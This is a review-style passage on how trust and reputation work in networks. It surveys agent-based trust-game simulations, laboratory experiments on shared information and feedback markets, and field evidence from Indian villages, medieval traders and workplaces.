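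Trust survived on scale-free networks only if agents compared total payoffs and first movers sent little of their money. When they sent 10 per cent and honest partners returned 30 per cent of the tripled amount, about 15 per cent of agents both trusted and repaid, and about 20 per cent trusted but cheated. At that rate, even an honest partner returned only 90 per cent of what the first mover sent, so she lost money. When honest partners returned 80 per cent of the tripled amount, about 45 per cent of agents trusted but cheated, and only 2 per cent trusted and repaid. A likely reason why trust survived is that hubs earn large totals whatever they do, so when little is at stake, their neighbours copy them even if their rules are poor.

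Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Inter-role reciprocity in evolutionary trust game on square lattices*, found that trust can survive on a lattice if the two roles are separate. Their lattice is laid out like a chessboard, with first movers on the white squares and second movers on the black ones. Each agent plays with its four adjacent neighbours, who have the other role, and copies one of its four diagonal neighbours, who have the same role. The payoffs are like those of Kumar and colleagues.

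When first movers send everything, trust is most common if honest second movers return about 36 per cent of the tripled money. That share falls to about 20 per cent with a multiplier of six and about 10.5 per cent with a multiplier of twelve. In each case it is just above the share at which the first mover breaks even.

Trust spreads in two steps. Honest second movers next to trusting first movers earn something, while dishonest ones in areas without trust earn nothing because they have nobody to cheat. Where these areas meet, the dishonest second movers copy the honest ones. First movers beside these newly honest agents then see that trusting neighbours earn more than they do, and begin to trust as well.

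Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Offer of a reward does not always promote trust in spatial games*, explain why trust collapses when honest agents return more. Trust lasts only if first movers stop sending money soon after a cheat appears, and higher returns give them a reason to continue. If honest agents return 40 per cent, a first mover who sends 1 unit gets back 1.2, so she gains from sending only if more than 1/1.2, or 83 per cent, of her neighbours are honest. With one cheat among her four neighbours, only 75 per cent are honest, so she keeps her money and the cheat soon earns nothing. If honest agents return 60 per cent, the threshold is 56 per cent and she goes on sending. The cheat then earns 3 from her while its honest neighbours earn 1.2, and they copy it until nobody around her is honest. The tipping point is a return of four ninths, or 44 per cent.

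Zhang and colleagues then let first movers pay a small extra cost to reward honest second movers. Honesty becomes more profitable than cheating if the reward is worth more than the amount returned. When honest agents returned 60 per cent and giving a reward cost 0.1, a reward worth 2 led every first mover to trust and every second mover to repay. With a reward worth 6, only about 63 per cent of second movers repaid, and with larger rewards some first movers stopped trusting. First movers who trust without rewarding benefit from their neighbours' rewards and avoid the cost, so they displace the rewarders, and the second movers around them then have no reason to be honest. A higher cost can help, because agents who neither reward nor repay die out faster in the areas where trust collapses, and rewarders can then take over. The rewards are very generous, however, since one worth 2 brings the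 recipient twenty times what it costs the giver.

### Groups and changing roles

Some models extend the trust game to groups. In the original version, which Lim and Masuda (2024) describe in *To Be a Truster or Not to Be*, agents are investors, honest trustees or dishonest trustees. An investor who copies a successful trustee becomes a trustee, and the investors die out unless another mechanism supports trust.

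Lim and Masuda made every agent alternate between the roles of investor and trustee, as many people both buy and sell. In each group, the trustees shared the proceeds of the investments, and honest trustees passed some on to the investors. An agent's average payoff across the two roles determined whether others copied it. Trust died out when any agent could meet any other, but it could survive on a lattice of 1,024 agents and on networks with hubs.

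On the lattice, trust survived under a wider range of payoffs if each additional investment yielded more than the one before, but such increasing returns made trust less likely on networks with hubs. Placing agents who both trusted and repaid in the best-connected quarter of positions at the start promoted trust. Placing agents who repaid but never trusted there had a similar effect.

Kumar and colleagues found no trust on lattices, although their agents also played both roles. Much of the disagreement probably comes from the payoffs. In their game, repaying only moves money from one player to the other. In Lim and Masuda's game, with one investor and one trustee, an honest trustee who earns 80 per cent of what a cheat would earn gives up 0.2, and the investor gains 1.8. Zhang and colleagues cite a rule that cooperation spreads on a network if the recipient's gain divided by the giver's loss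 exceeds the average number of neighbours. This ratio is 9 in Lim and Masuda's example and 1 in Kumar and colleagues' game, and agents on both square lattices have four neighbours. The rule comes from simpler games, so it is only a rough guide. Wang and colleagues obtained trust with a ratio of 1 by changing who copies whom.

### What the results depend on

In these examples, whether trust emerged depended on whether agents compared totals or averages, and on whether they copied one role's rule or both. Agents who learn from their own experience may behave differently. Zheng and colleagues used such agents in 2024. According to *The Dynamics of Trust* (Berahman and Eshaghi Gordji, 2026), high levels of trust emerged when those agents considered both past results and expected future returns.

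Noise has a less consistent effect. When Kumar and colleagues raised K, the noise in copying, from 0.1 to 10 in a population without a network, about 10 per cent of agents still trusted, but only about 1 per cent both trusted and repaid. With that much noise, agents hardly distinguish good rules from bad ones. Lim and Masuda also made copying much noisier, let agents change rules at random, and changed the population size and the number of links. Their lattice and hub networks still differed in the same ways. Neither study let agents make the wrong move by accident, though such mistakes make a large difference in the alternating game. Chavalarias expects them to reduce cooperation among agents with address books without ending it, but has not tested this.

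The rules that the researcher allows can determine the outcome. In Chavalarias's model, a few altruists could never spread among selfish agents without reciprocators, although altruists can often persist once their share passes a certain threshold. In the simulation by Kumar and colleagues, adding one agent who always trusted and always repaid kept a small share of the other 499 trusting. Chavalarias cites a proof that no general procedure can determine whether a given strategy will take over a given population in the spatial prisoner's dilemma, so researchers have to test each new set of rules separately.

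Simulations can also be hard to reproduce. In *A Replication That Failed*, Will and Hegselmann (2008) report that they could not reproduce a model that Macy and Yoshimichi Sato published in 2002 to explain why Americans trust strangers more than Japanese people do.

Of these models, only the one by Boero and colleagues has agents fitted to people's measured behaviour, and those people could not choose their partners. Chavalarias notes that most of the stable mixtures contain more reciprocators than altruists, as experiments do. But the mixture in the long simulation run described above has slightly more altruists than reciprocators, whereas reciprocators were far more common than altruists among the Zurich students in the experiment by Miettinen and colleagues.

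## Do people in networks behave as the models predict?

Second movers cheat less when others will hear about it, much as the models predict. First movers respond less to this protection than they could, and rely mostly on what they have seen or heard a second mover do. The most direct test of the best-known model used the simultaneous game and found no gain from reputation.

### Two first movers, one second mover

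*Trust in triads* (Buskens, Raub and van der Veer, 2010) reports an experiment at Utrecht University with groups of three, much like Nora, Petra and Omar. In each of 15 rounds, two first movers each played a trust game with the same second mover. Both players in a game got 10 points if the first mover withheld trust and 20 if the second mover honoured it. If the second mover abused it, he got 40 and the first mover got nothing, so the trust threshold was one half. *Embedded Trust* (2008), an earlier presentation of the experiment by the same researchers, reports that 72 people played 2,160 of these games, and each took all three roles in different groups.

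In half of the games, each first mover knew only how the second mover had treated her. In the other half, both first movers learned the result of every game. Comparing the two halves directly would mix control with learning, so the researchers estimated how likely each choice was given what the player had already seen. If two first movers have seen the same mixture of honoured and abused trust, learning can't explain a difference in their choices, but control can if only one of them knows that another first mover will hear of any abuse.

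First movers placed trust 71 per cent of the time. They trusted more if the second mover had honoured their own trust or the other first mover's, and less if he had abused either. They also trusted more when they had more rounds left in which to punish him themselves. But first movers with the same experience trusted no more in groups where the other first mover would hear of any abuse, and trust lasted no longer in those groups.

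Second movers honoured trust more often when both first movers would learn of their choice. This effect grew as the last round approached and each first mover alone had less power to punish. In the last two rounds, it weakened in games with the first mover who played second in the round, who had nobody left to warn after the very last game.

First movers could therefore have relied on second movers more than they did. Buskens and colleagues suggest that the first mover's reasoning has one step too many for beginners. Omar only has to foresee that he will lose Petra's bread if he cheats Nora, while Nora has to foresee that Omar will foresee this. They found some evidence that people who had already been second movers paid more attention to shared information when they became first movers. Purchasing managers who judged hypothetical deals also took shared information into account. *Trust in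 triads: Experience effects* (Van Miltenburg, Buskens and Raub, 2012) extended the experiment to study the role of experience, but a later review counts it among the studies in which networks had no effect.

### Paying to share information

That review comes from *Investments in and returns on network embeddedness* (Frey, Buskens and Corten, 2019), which also reports an experiment in which 342 people in Utrecht played a shorter version of the game. Each first mover met the second mover three times. Both players got 30 points if the first mover withheld trust and 50 if the second mover honoured it. If the second mover abused trust, the first mover got nothing and the second mover usually got 100. The computer made some second movers "friendly", which meant that they earned nothing by abusing trust. First movers knew only that the chance of meeting a friendly one was 5, 20 or 40 per cent. All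 three are below the trust threshold of 60 per cent, so in a single game a first mover who expected everyone to choose whatever earned them more points should have withheld trust.

In some groups the experimenters decided whether the first movers shared information. In others, the two first movers could set up a link by paying 20 points each, or the second mover could do so by paying 40. The table shows how much more often, in percentage points, people placed or honoured trust when the link existed. It covers only games in which the first mover had not yet seen trust abused, and it leaves out the friendly second movers, who almost always honoured trust.

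| Who created the link | Trust placed, by chance of a friendly second mover (5%, 20%, 40%) | Trust honoured, by the same chances |
|---|---|---|
| The experimenters | +22, +22, +2 | +30, +40, +19 |
| The two first movers | +30, +26, +20 | +22, +29, +21 |
| The second mover | +28, +20, +28 | +35, +28, +38 |

Where the experimenters created the link, the second movers' greater honesty must come from control, because they always saw every choice in their group and so learned nothing new from the link. The first movers' greater trust is harder to interpret. A first mover who has seen no abuse in her own games or in somebody else's has better evidence than one who knows only about her own, so learning could explain much of the increase even though nobody in the table had seen any abuse.

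Raub and colleagues predicted that people would pay for a link when the trust problem was neither too small nor too large, but payment did not follow this pattern. First movers offered to pay about half the time, whatever the chance of a friendly partner. Second movers, who should have valued the link most, paid 31, 20 and 28 per cent of the time in the three conditions, or in only 26 per cent of groups overall. That rate would be high if they had known what they would earn. The link raised the group's total earnings in every condition, but on average second movers who could profit from cheating never earned back the 40 points they paid for it, and friendly ones did so only when the chance of a friendly partner was 5 per cent.

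Links that the players chose raised trust by about 10 points more than links that the experimenters imposed, mainly when 40 per cent of second movers were friendly. First movers who care about information may be more willing both to pay for it and to act on it. A second mover who pays could also be signalling that he is honest, but the signal was weak, since 29 per cent of the friendly ones paid, compared with 25 per cent of the others.

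Once the link existed, information travelled along it for free. Frey and colleagues report that in experiments where people must pay a little to pass on each piece of information, they share much less of it, and trust is lower than with free information but higher than with none. In one experiment, a substantial fraction of second movers hid their identity when they could do so for free.

### Strangers with a record

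An online marketplace replaces gossip with a record that every buyer can read. Bolton, Katok and Ockenfels (2004), in *How Effective Are Electronic Reputation Mechanisms?*, set up three small markets with 144 students at Penn State University. A buyer could keep 35 cents or send it to a seller. Both got 50 cents if the seller shipped the goods, but if he didn't, he got 70 and the buyer got nothing. The buyer therefore needed a 70 per cent chance of delivery to break even on average. Each market ran for 30 rounds, and the students alternated between buying and selling.

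| Market | What the buyer knew | Bought, all sellers | Bought, sellers with no previous orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strangers | Nothing about the seller | 37% | 65% |
| Feedback | Every earlier decision of a seller she had never met | 56% | 77% |
| Partners | Every earlier decision of the one seller she always met | 83% | 93% |

Completed deals were 2.8 times as common in the feedback market as among strangers, and 1.8 times as common among partners as in the feedback market. Because each market had only three sessions, the difference in buying between the strangers and feedback markets is not quite significant (p = 0.08), but the three markets ranked in the same order for buying, shipping and completed deals.

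Buyers in the feedback market benefited from learning about sellers' past behaviour. Those who bought from a seller who had shipped his last order earned 40 cents on average, which means that 80 per cent of these sellers shipped again. Those who bought from a seller who had kept the last buyer's money earned 17 cents, which means that only about a third of these sellers shipped. Control also mattered, since trade collapsed in the last two rounds of both the feedback and the partners markets, when sellers had little left to gain from a good reputation.

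Standard theory predicts no difference between these two markets, because a seller has the same reason to be honest whether the next buyer remembers his conduct or reads about it. Bolton and colleagues attribute the gap to who benefits from the information. In the feedback market, a buyer who tries a new seller earns 31 cents on average, 4 cents less than if she kept her money, and what she learns helps only later buyers. When the same partners keep trading, the buyer who takes the risk uses what she learns herself.

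In the feedback market, when a seller had delivered his last order, buyers bought from him 67 per cent of the time if their own last order had arrived, but 58 per cent of the time if another seller had cheated them. An honest seller therefore makes his customers more willing to buy from his competitors, while one who cheats makes them less willing.

These buyers received complete and accurate records automatically. On eBay, according to research that Bolton and colleagues cite, buyers left feedback after only about half of all deals, although 89 per cent of deals were between people who traded with each other only once. Feedback may therefore work better in the laboratory than in real markets.

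### Choosing whom to deal with

Buyers in these markets could refuse a seller but not look for another. Huck, Lünser and Tyran (2012), in *Competition fosters trust*, found that efficiency in a trust game quadrupled when first movers could identify second movers, but still reached only a third of the maximum. Letting first movers see everyone's complete history as well made no difference. When first movers could choose their partner, even a little information almost eliminated the trust problem.

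An earlier experiment, *Pricing and Trust* (Huck, Ruchala and Tyran, 2007), shows in more detail what letting buyers choose their sellers adds. In groups of eight, four buyers and four sellers traded for 30 periods, and everybody could see each seller's whole record. In some groups the computer assigned buyers to sellers at random, and in others the buyers chose. In half of the groups the price was fixed at 55 points, and in the rest the sellers set it.

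| How buyers met sellers | Average price | Buyers who bought | Sales of high quality | Successful deals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random, fixed price | 55 | 51% | 73% | 37% |
| By choice, fixed price | 55 | 90% | 94% | 85% |
| At random, sellers set price | 60 | 36% | 60% | 22% |
| By choice, sellers set price | 47 | 85% | 80% | 68% |

Letting buyers choose their seller strengthens control and makes learning more useful. A seller with a bad record risks having no buyers, and so earning nothing in this experiment, while a buyer who sees a bad record can go elsewhere instead of giving up the purchase. We can't tell from the quality figures alone how much control and learning each contributed, because average quality rises both when sellers become more honest and when buyers switch to sellers who already were. In the simulations by Boero and colleagues, where agents could leave their partners,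 all of the improvement came from switching.

Price competition weakened the discipline on sellers. At a price of 55, a buyer earned 30 from good quality, 5 from bad and 20 from not buying, so buying was worthwhile only if the chance of good quality was more than 60 per cent. At 47, the payoffs were 38, 13 and 20, and the threshold fell to 28 per cent. Buyers could therefore be less careful, and almost a fifth of the goods they bought were bad, compared with 6 per cent at the fixed price.

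### A test that found no gain

The experiments described so far used the trust game. Corten and colleagues tested Raub and Weesie's original prediction using the simultaneous prisoner's dilemma, with 156 participants, almost all students, at two American universities. Participants were in groups of six, and in each of 40 rounds everybody played separately against two of the other five. In thirteen groups, participants saw only their own results, and in the other thirteen they saw everybody's in the group.

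With shared information, cooperation was slightly lower at one university and slightly higher at the other. Neither difference was significant, and they cancel out when combined. The model also predicts more cooperation when two players meet for the first time, because both know that others are watching. At both universities, these first meetings were, if anything, less cooperative.

In a 1995 experiment, Anatol Rapoport, Andreas Diekmann and Axel Franzen found cooperation about 19 percentage points higher when players had information about others, but did not test whether the difference was significant. Corten and colleagues calculate that five groups in each condition would usually be enough to detect a gain of that size, so their null result makes a gain that large unlikely, though they could have missed a smaller one. The players in the 1995 experiment also had a simpler task, with one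 partner per round and information only about that partner's past choices.

The design may have left little room for the network to affect behavior. A game that lasts 40 rounds on average continues with probability 0.975, far above the thresholds of 0.71 without shared information and 0.5 with it. The comparison is rough because the number of rounds was fixed, but players probably had good reason to cooperate with each partner whether or not anyone else learned how they had behaved.

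Using the simultaneous game may matter too. When Petra hears that Omar defected in such a game, she can't tell whether he was greedy, afraid or punishing Nora. Raub and Weesie's players punish him whatever his reason. Suppose Nora defects against Omar by mistake. Petra hears of it and defects against Nora. Quentin hears of both defections and punishes both players, and defection spreads until nobody cooperates. In the trust game, Petra would punish a cheat by refusing to deal with him, which nobody can mistake for cheating.

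Corten and colleagues also suspect that shared information spreads the effects of mistakes. If so, cooperation should vary more between groups that share information, with some doing well and others badly. It did at the second university, where the standard deviation across groups towards the end was about 13 percentage points with shared information and 6 without. (The paper's table has these the other way round, but its text and other results imply that the column headings are reversed.) At the first university the difference was not significant and came from a single group.

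A simultaneous player also has to reason as both first and second mover at once. The Utrecht experiment suggests that people understand how gossip threatens them but not how it protects them. In the trust game, a first mover who trusts for some other reason still benefits from the second mover's fear of gossip. In the simultaneous game, a player who doesn't see that her partner has this fear may defect to protect herself, which leaves both worse off.

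This can't be the whole explanation, because Rapoport, Diekmann and Franzen also used the simultaneous game and found a gain, while Huck, Lünser and Tyran found that complete histories added nothing in a trust game. None of these experiments varied the order of moves within the same network, which would be needed to settle the question.

### Bringing real friends into the laboratory

Strangers in a laboratory have no past or future relationship with each other. Glaeser and colleagues' study of Harvard students found that trust and trustworthiness both rose when partners were socially closer. *Directed trust and trustworthiness in a social network* reports the same pattern, though both declined little further with distance beyond friends of friends. People also tended to trust popular people more.

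Friends may simply like each other, however, or know each other's character. In 2009, Stephen Leider, Markus Mobius and colleagues separated some of these motives by having students at an American university divide money with named friends or strangers. The recipient would learn who had decided in some cases but not in others. Students gave friends about 52 per cent more than strangers even when the friend would never find out. Where giving increased the total, the prospect of the friend finding out added about another 24 per cent. Most of the generosity towards friends therefore did not depend on future reward. The recipients had no decision to make, so the study measures generosity and the hope of a later favour, but not trust.

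Chandrasekhar, Kinnan and Larreguy (2016), in *Social Networks as Contract Enforcement*, studied this problem in 34 villages in the south Indian state of Karnataka, where an earlier survey had mapped who visited, advised and lent to whom. Pairs of villagers played a risk-sharing game. In each round, one partner received 250 rupees, roughly two days' wages, and the other received nothing. Before knowing who would receive the money, each partner promised an amount to hand over if they got it. In one version, the experimenters enforced these promises. In another, the lucky partner could change their mind after receiving the money. The game continued after each round with a probability of five sixths, and at the end the experimenters paid out one randomly chosen round, which gave participants good reason to want steady amounts.

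When nobody enforced the promises, each extra step of social distance between partners lowered transfers by 3.5 per cent of the average transfer under enforcement and made consumption 6.6 per cent more variable. Transfers were about 2.8 per cent higher when a partner was one standard deviation more central in the village, and so better placed to spread bad news. Distance and centrality made no such difference under enforcement. The effects are modest, but the estimates are probably too small because the survey included interviews with fewer than half of the households and so missed some ties.

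The researchers assigned partners at random and had the same people play both versions, so they can rule out that close partners were more generous by a fixed amount. They acknowledge that they can't rule out every trait that makes people behave differently when nobody enforces a promise. Villagers also knew they would go on living together. In Karlan and colleagues' terms, they could put up their friendships as collateral.

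Breza, Chandrasekhar and Larreguy (2014), in *Social Structure and Institutional Design*, used the trust game itself and added a third villager who either only watched or could also punish. In the later version, *Network Centrality and Informal Institutions* (2015), which covers 40 villages, a punisher at the 75th percentile of centrality raised efficiency by 21 per cent compared with one at the 25th. The researchers attribute two fifths of this to information and three fifths to enforcement. In the 2014 study, gains were largest when the two players were socially distant and could not sustain cooperation by themselves, and caste, wealth and elite status did not explain the results. A well-connected third party can therefore substitute for a friendship that two villagers lack. Information and enforcement do not correspond exactly to learning and control, though, because a second mover who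 fears that a witness will talk is responding to control.

### Traders, managers and nurses

The most famous historical case is the Maghribi traders, Jewish merchants who did business around the Mediterranean in the eleventh century. They sent goods to agents in distant ports, who could easily have kept the proceeds. In articles of 1989 and 1993, the economic historian Avner Greif argued from their surviving letters that they shared news of their agents' conduct and collectively refused to employ anyone who cheated. This is Nora and Petra's arrangement on a large scale. In 2012, Jeremy Edwards and Sheilagh Ogilvie reread the letters, found little evidence of collective punishment, and argued that the merchants also relied on courts. Greif defended his interpretation the same year. The dispute is hard to settle because a lack of boycotts could mean either that agents feared them and so rarely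 cheated, or that nobody organised any.

Acemoglu and Ozdaglar, drawing on work by Kaivan Munshi, attribute the Kathiawaris' rise in the Indian diamond trade partly to their ability to exclude anyone who cheated. But referrals and mutual support would have helped these newcomers even if every dealer had been honest. Some of them had also worked as cutters for the established firms, so they already knew the trade, and the group rose after Australia's Argyle mines opened and increased the supply of rough stones. A correlation between close ties and commercial success isn't enough to distinguish these explanations.

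Gossip can also destroy trust, as Ronald Burt and Marc Knez showed in 1995 with a survey of managers at a large American technology firm. Managers who already had a strong relationship tended to trust each other more if they shared contacts, while those with a weak relationship tended to distrust each other more. Burt and Knez suggest that people mostly pass on stories that fit what the listener already seems to think. If so, gossip strengthens opinions without necessarily making them more correct, unlike the accurate records in the experiments. The greater variation between groups at Corten's second university is consistent with this, although those players had only accurate information.

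Laboratory and field evidence mostly agree on learning. Buskens and colleagues compared their experiment with surveys of real transactions and studies of hypothetical ones, and found a good deal of support in all of them for the idea that first movers respond to what they hear from others. Barrera and van de Bunt (2009), in *Learning to trust*, followed everyone in the dialysis department of a Dutch hospital at four points in time and also found evidence of learning through informal communication. Following the same people over time helps to show whether communication or trust came first, but colleagues who talk also work together, and two people may trust the same nurse because both have seen her work rather than because they talked about her.

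The evidence on control conflicts more. Surveys and laboratory experiments have shown little sign that first movers trust more because they could warn others. Buskens and colleagues suspected that the surveys measured this poorly, until a controlled experiment gave the same result. In Lima, however, people borrowed more from friends with whom they shared other friends, and the Indian villagers relied more on partners close to them. One possible explanation is that villagers have had years to learn how a bad reputation hurts people, which fits the idea that first movers come to understand control with experience. Villagers may also trust neighbours because they like them or know them well. Or the networks may be a result of trust, since Corten and colleagues point out that people who cooperate tend to keep dealing with each other, so close groups might form where cooperation already works.
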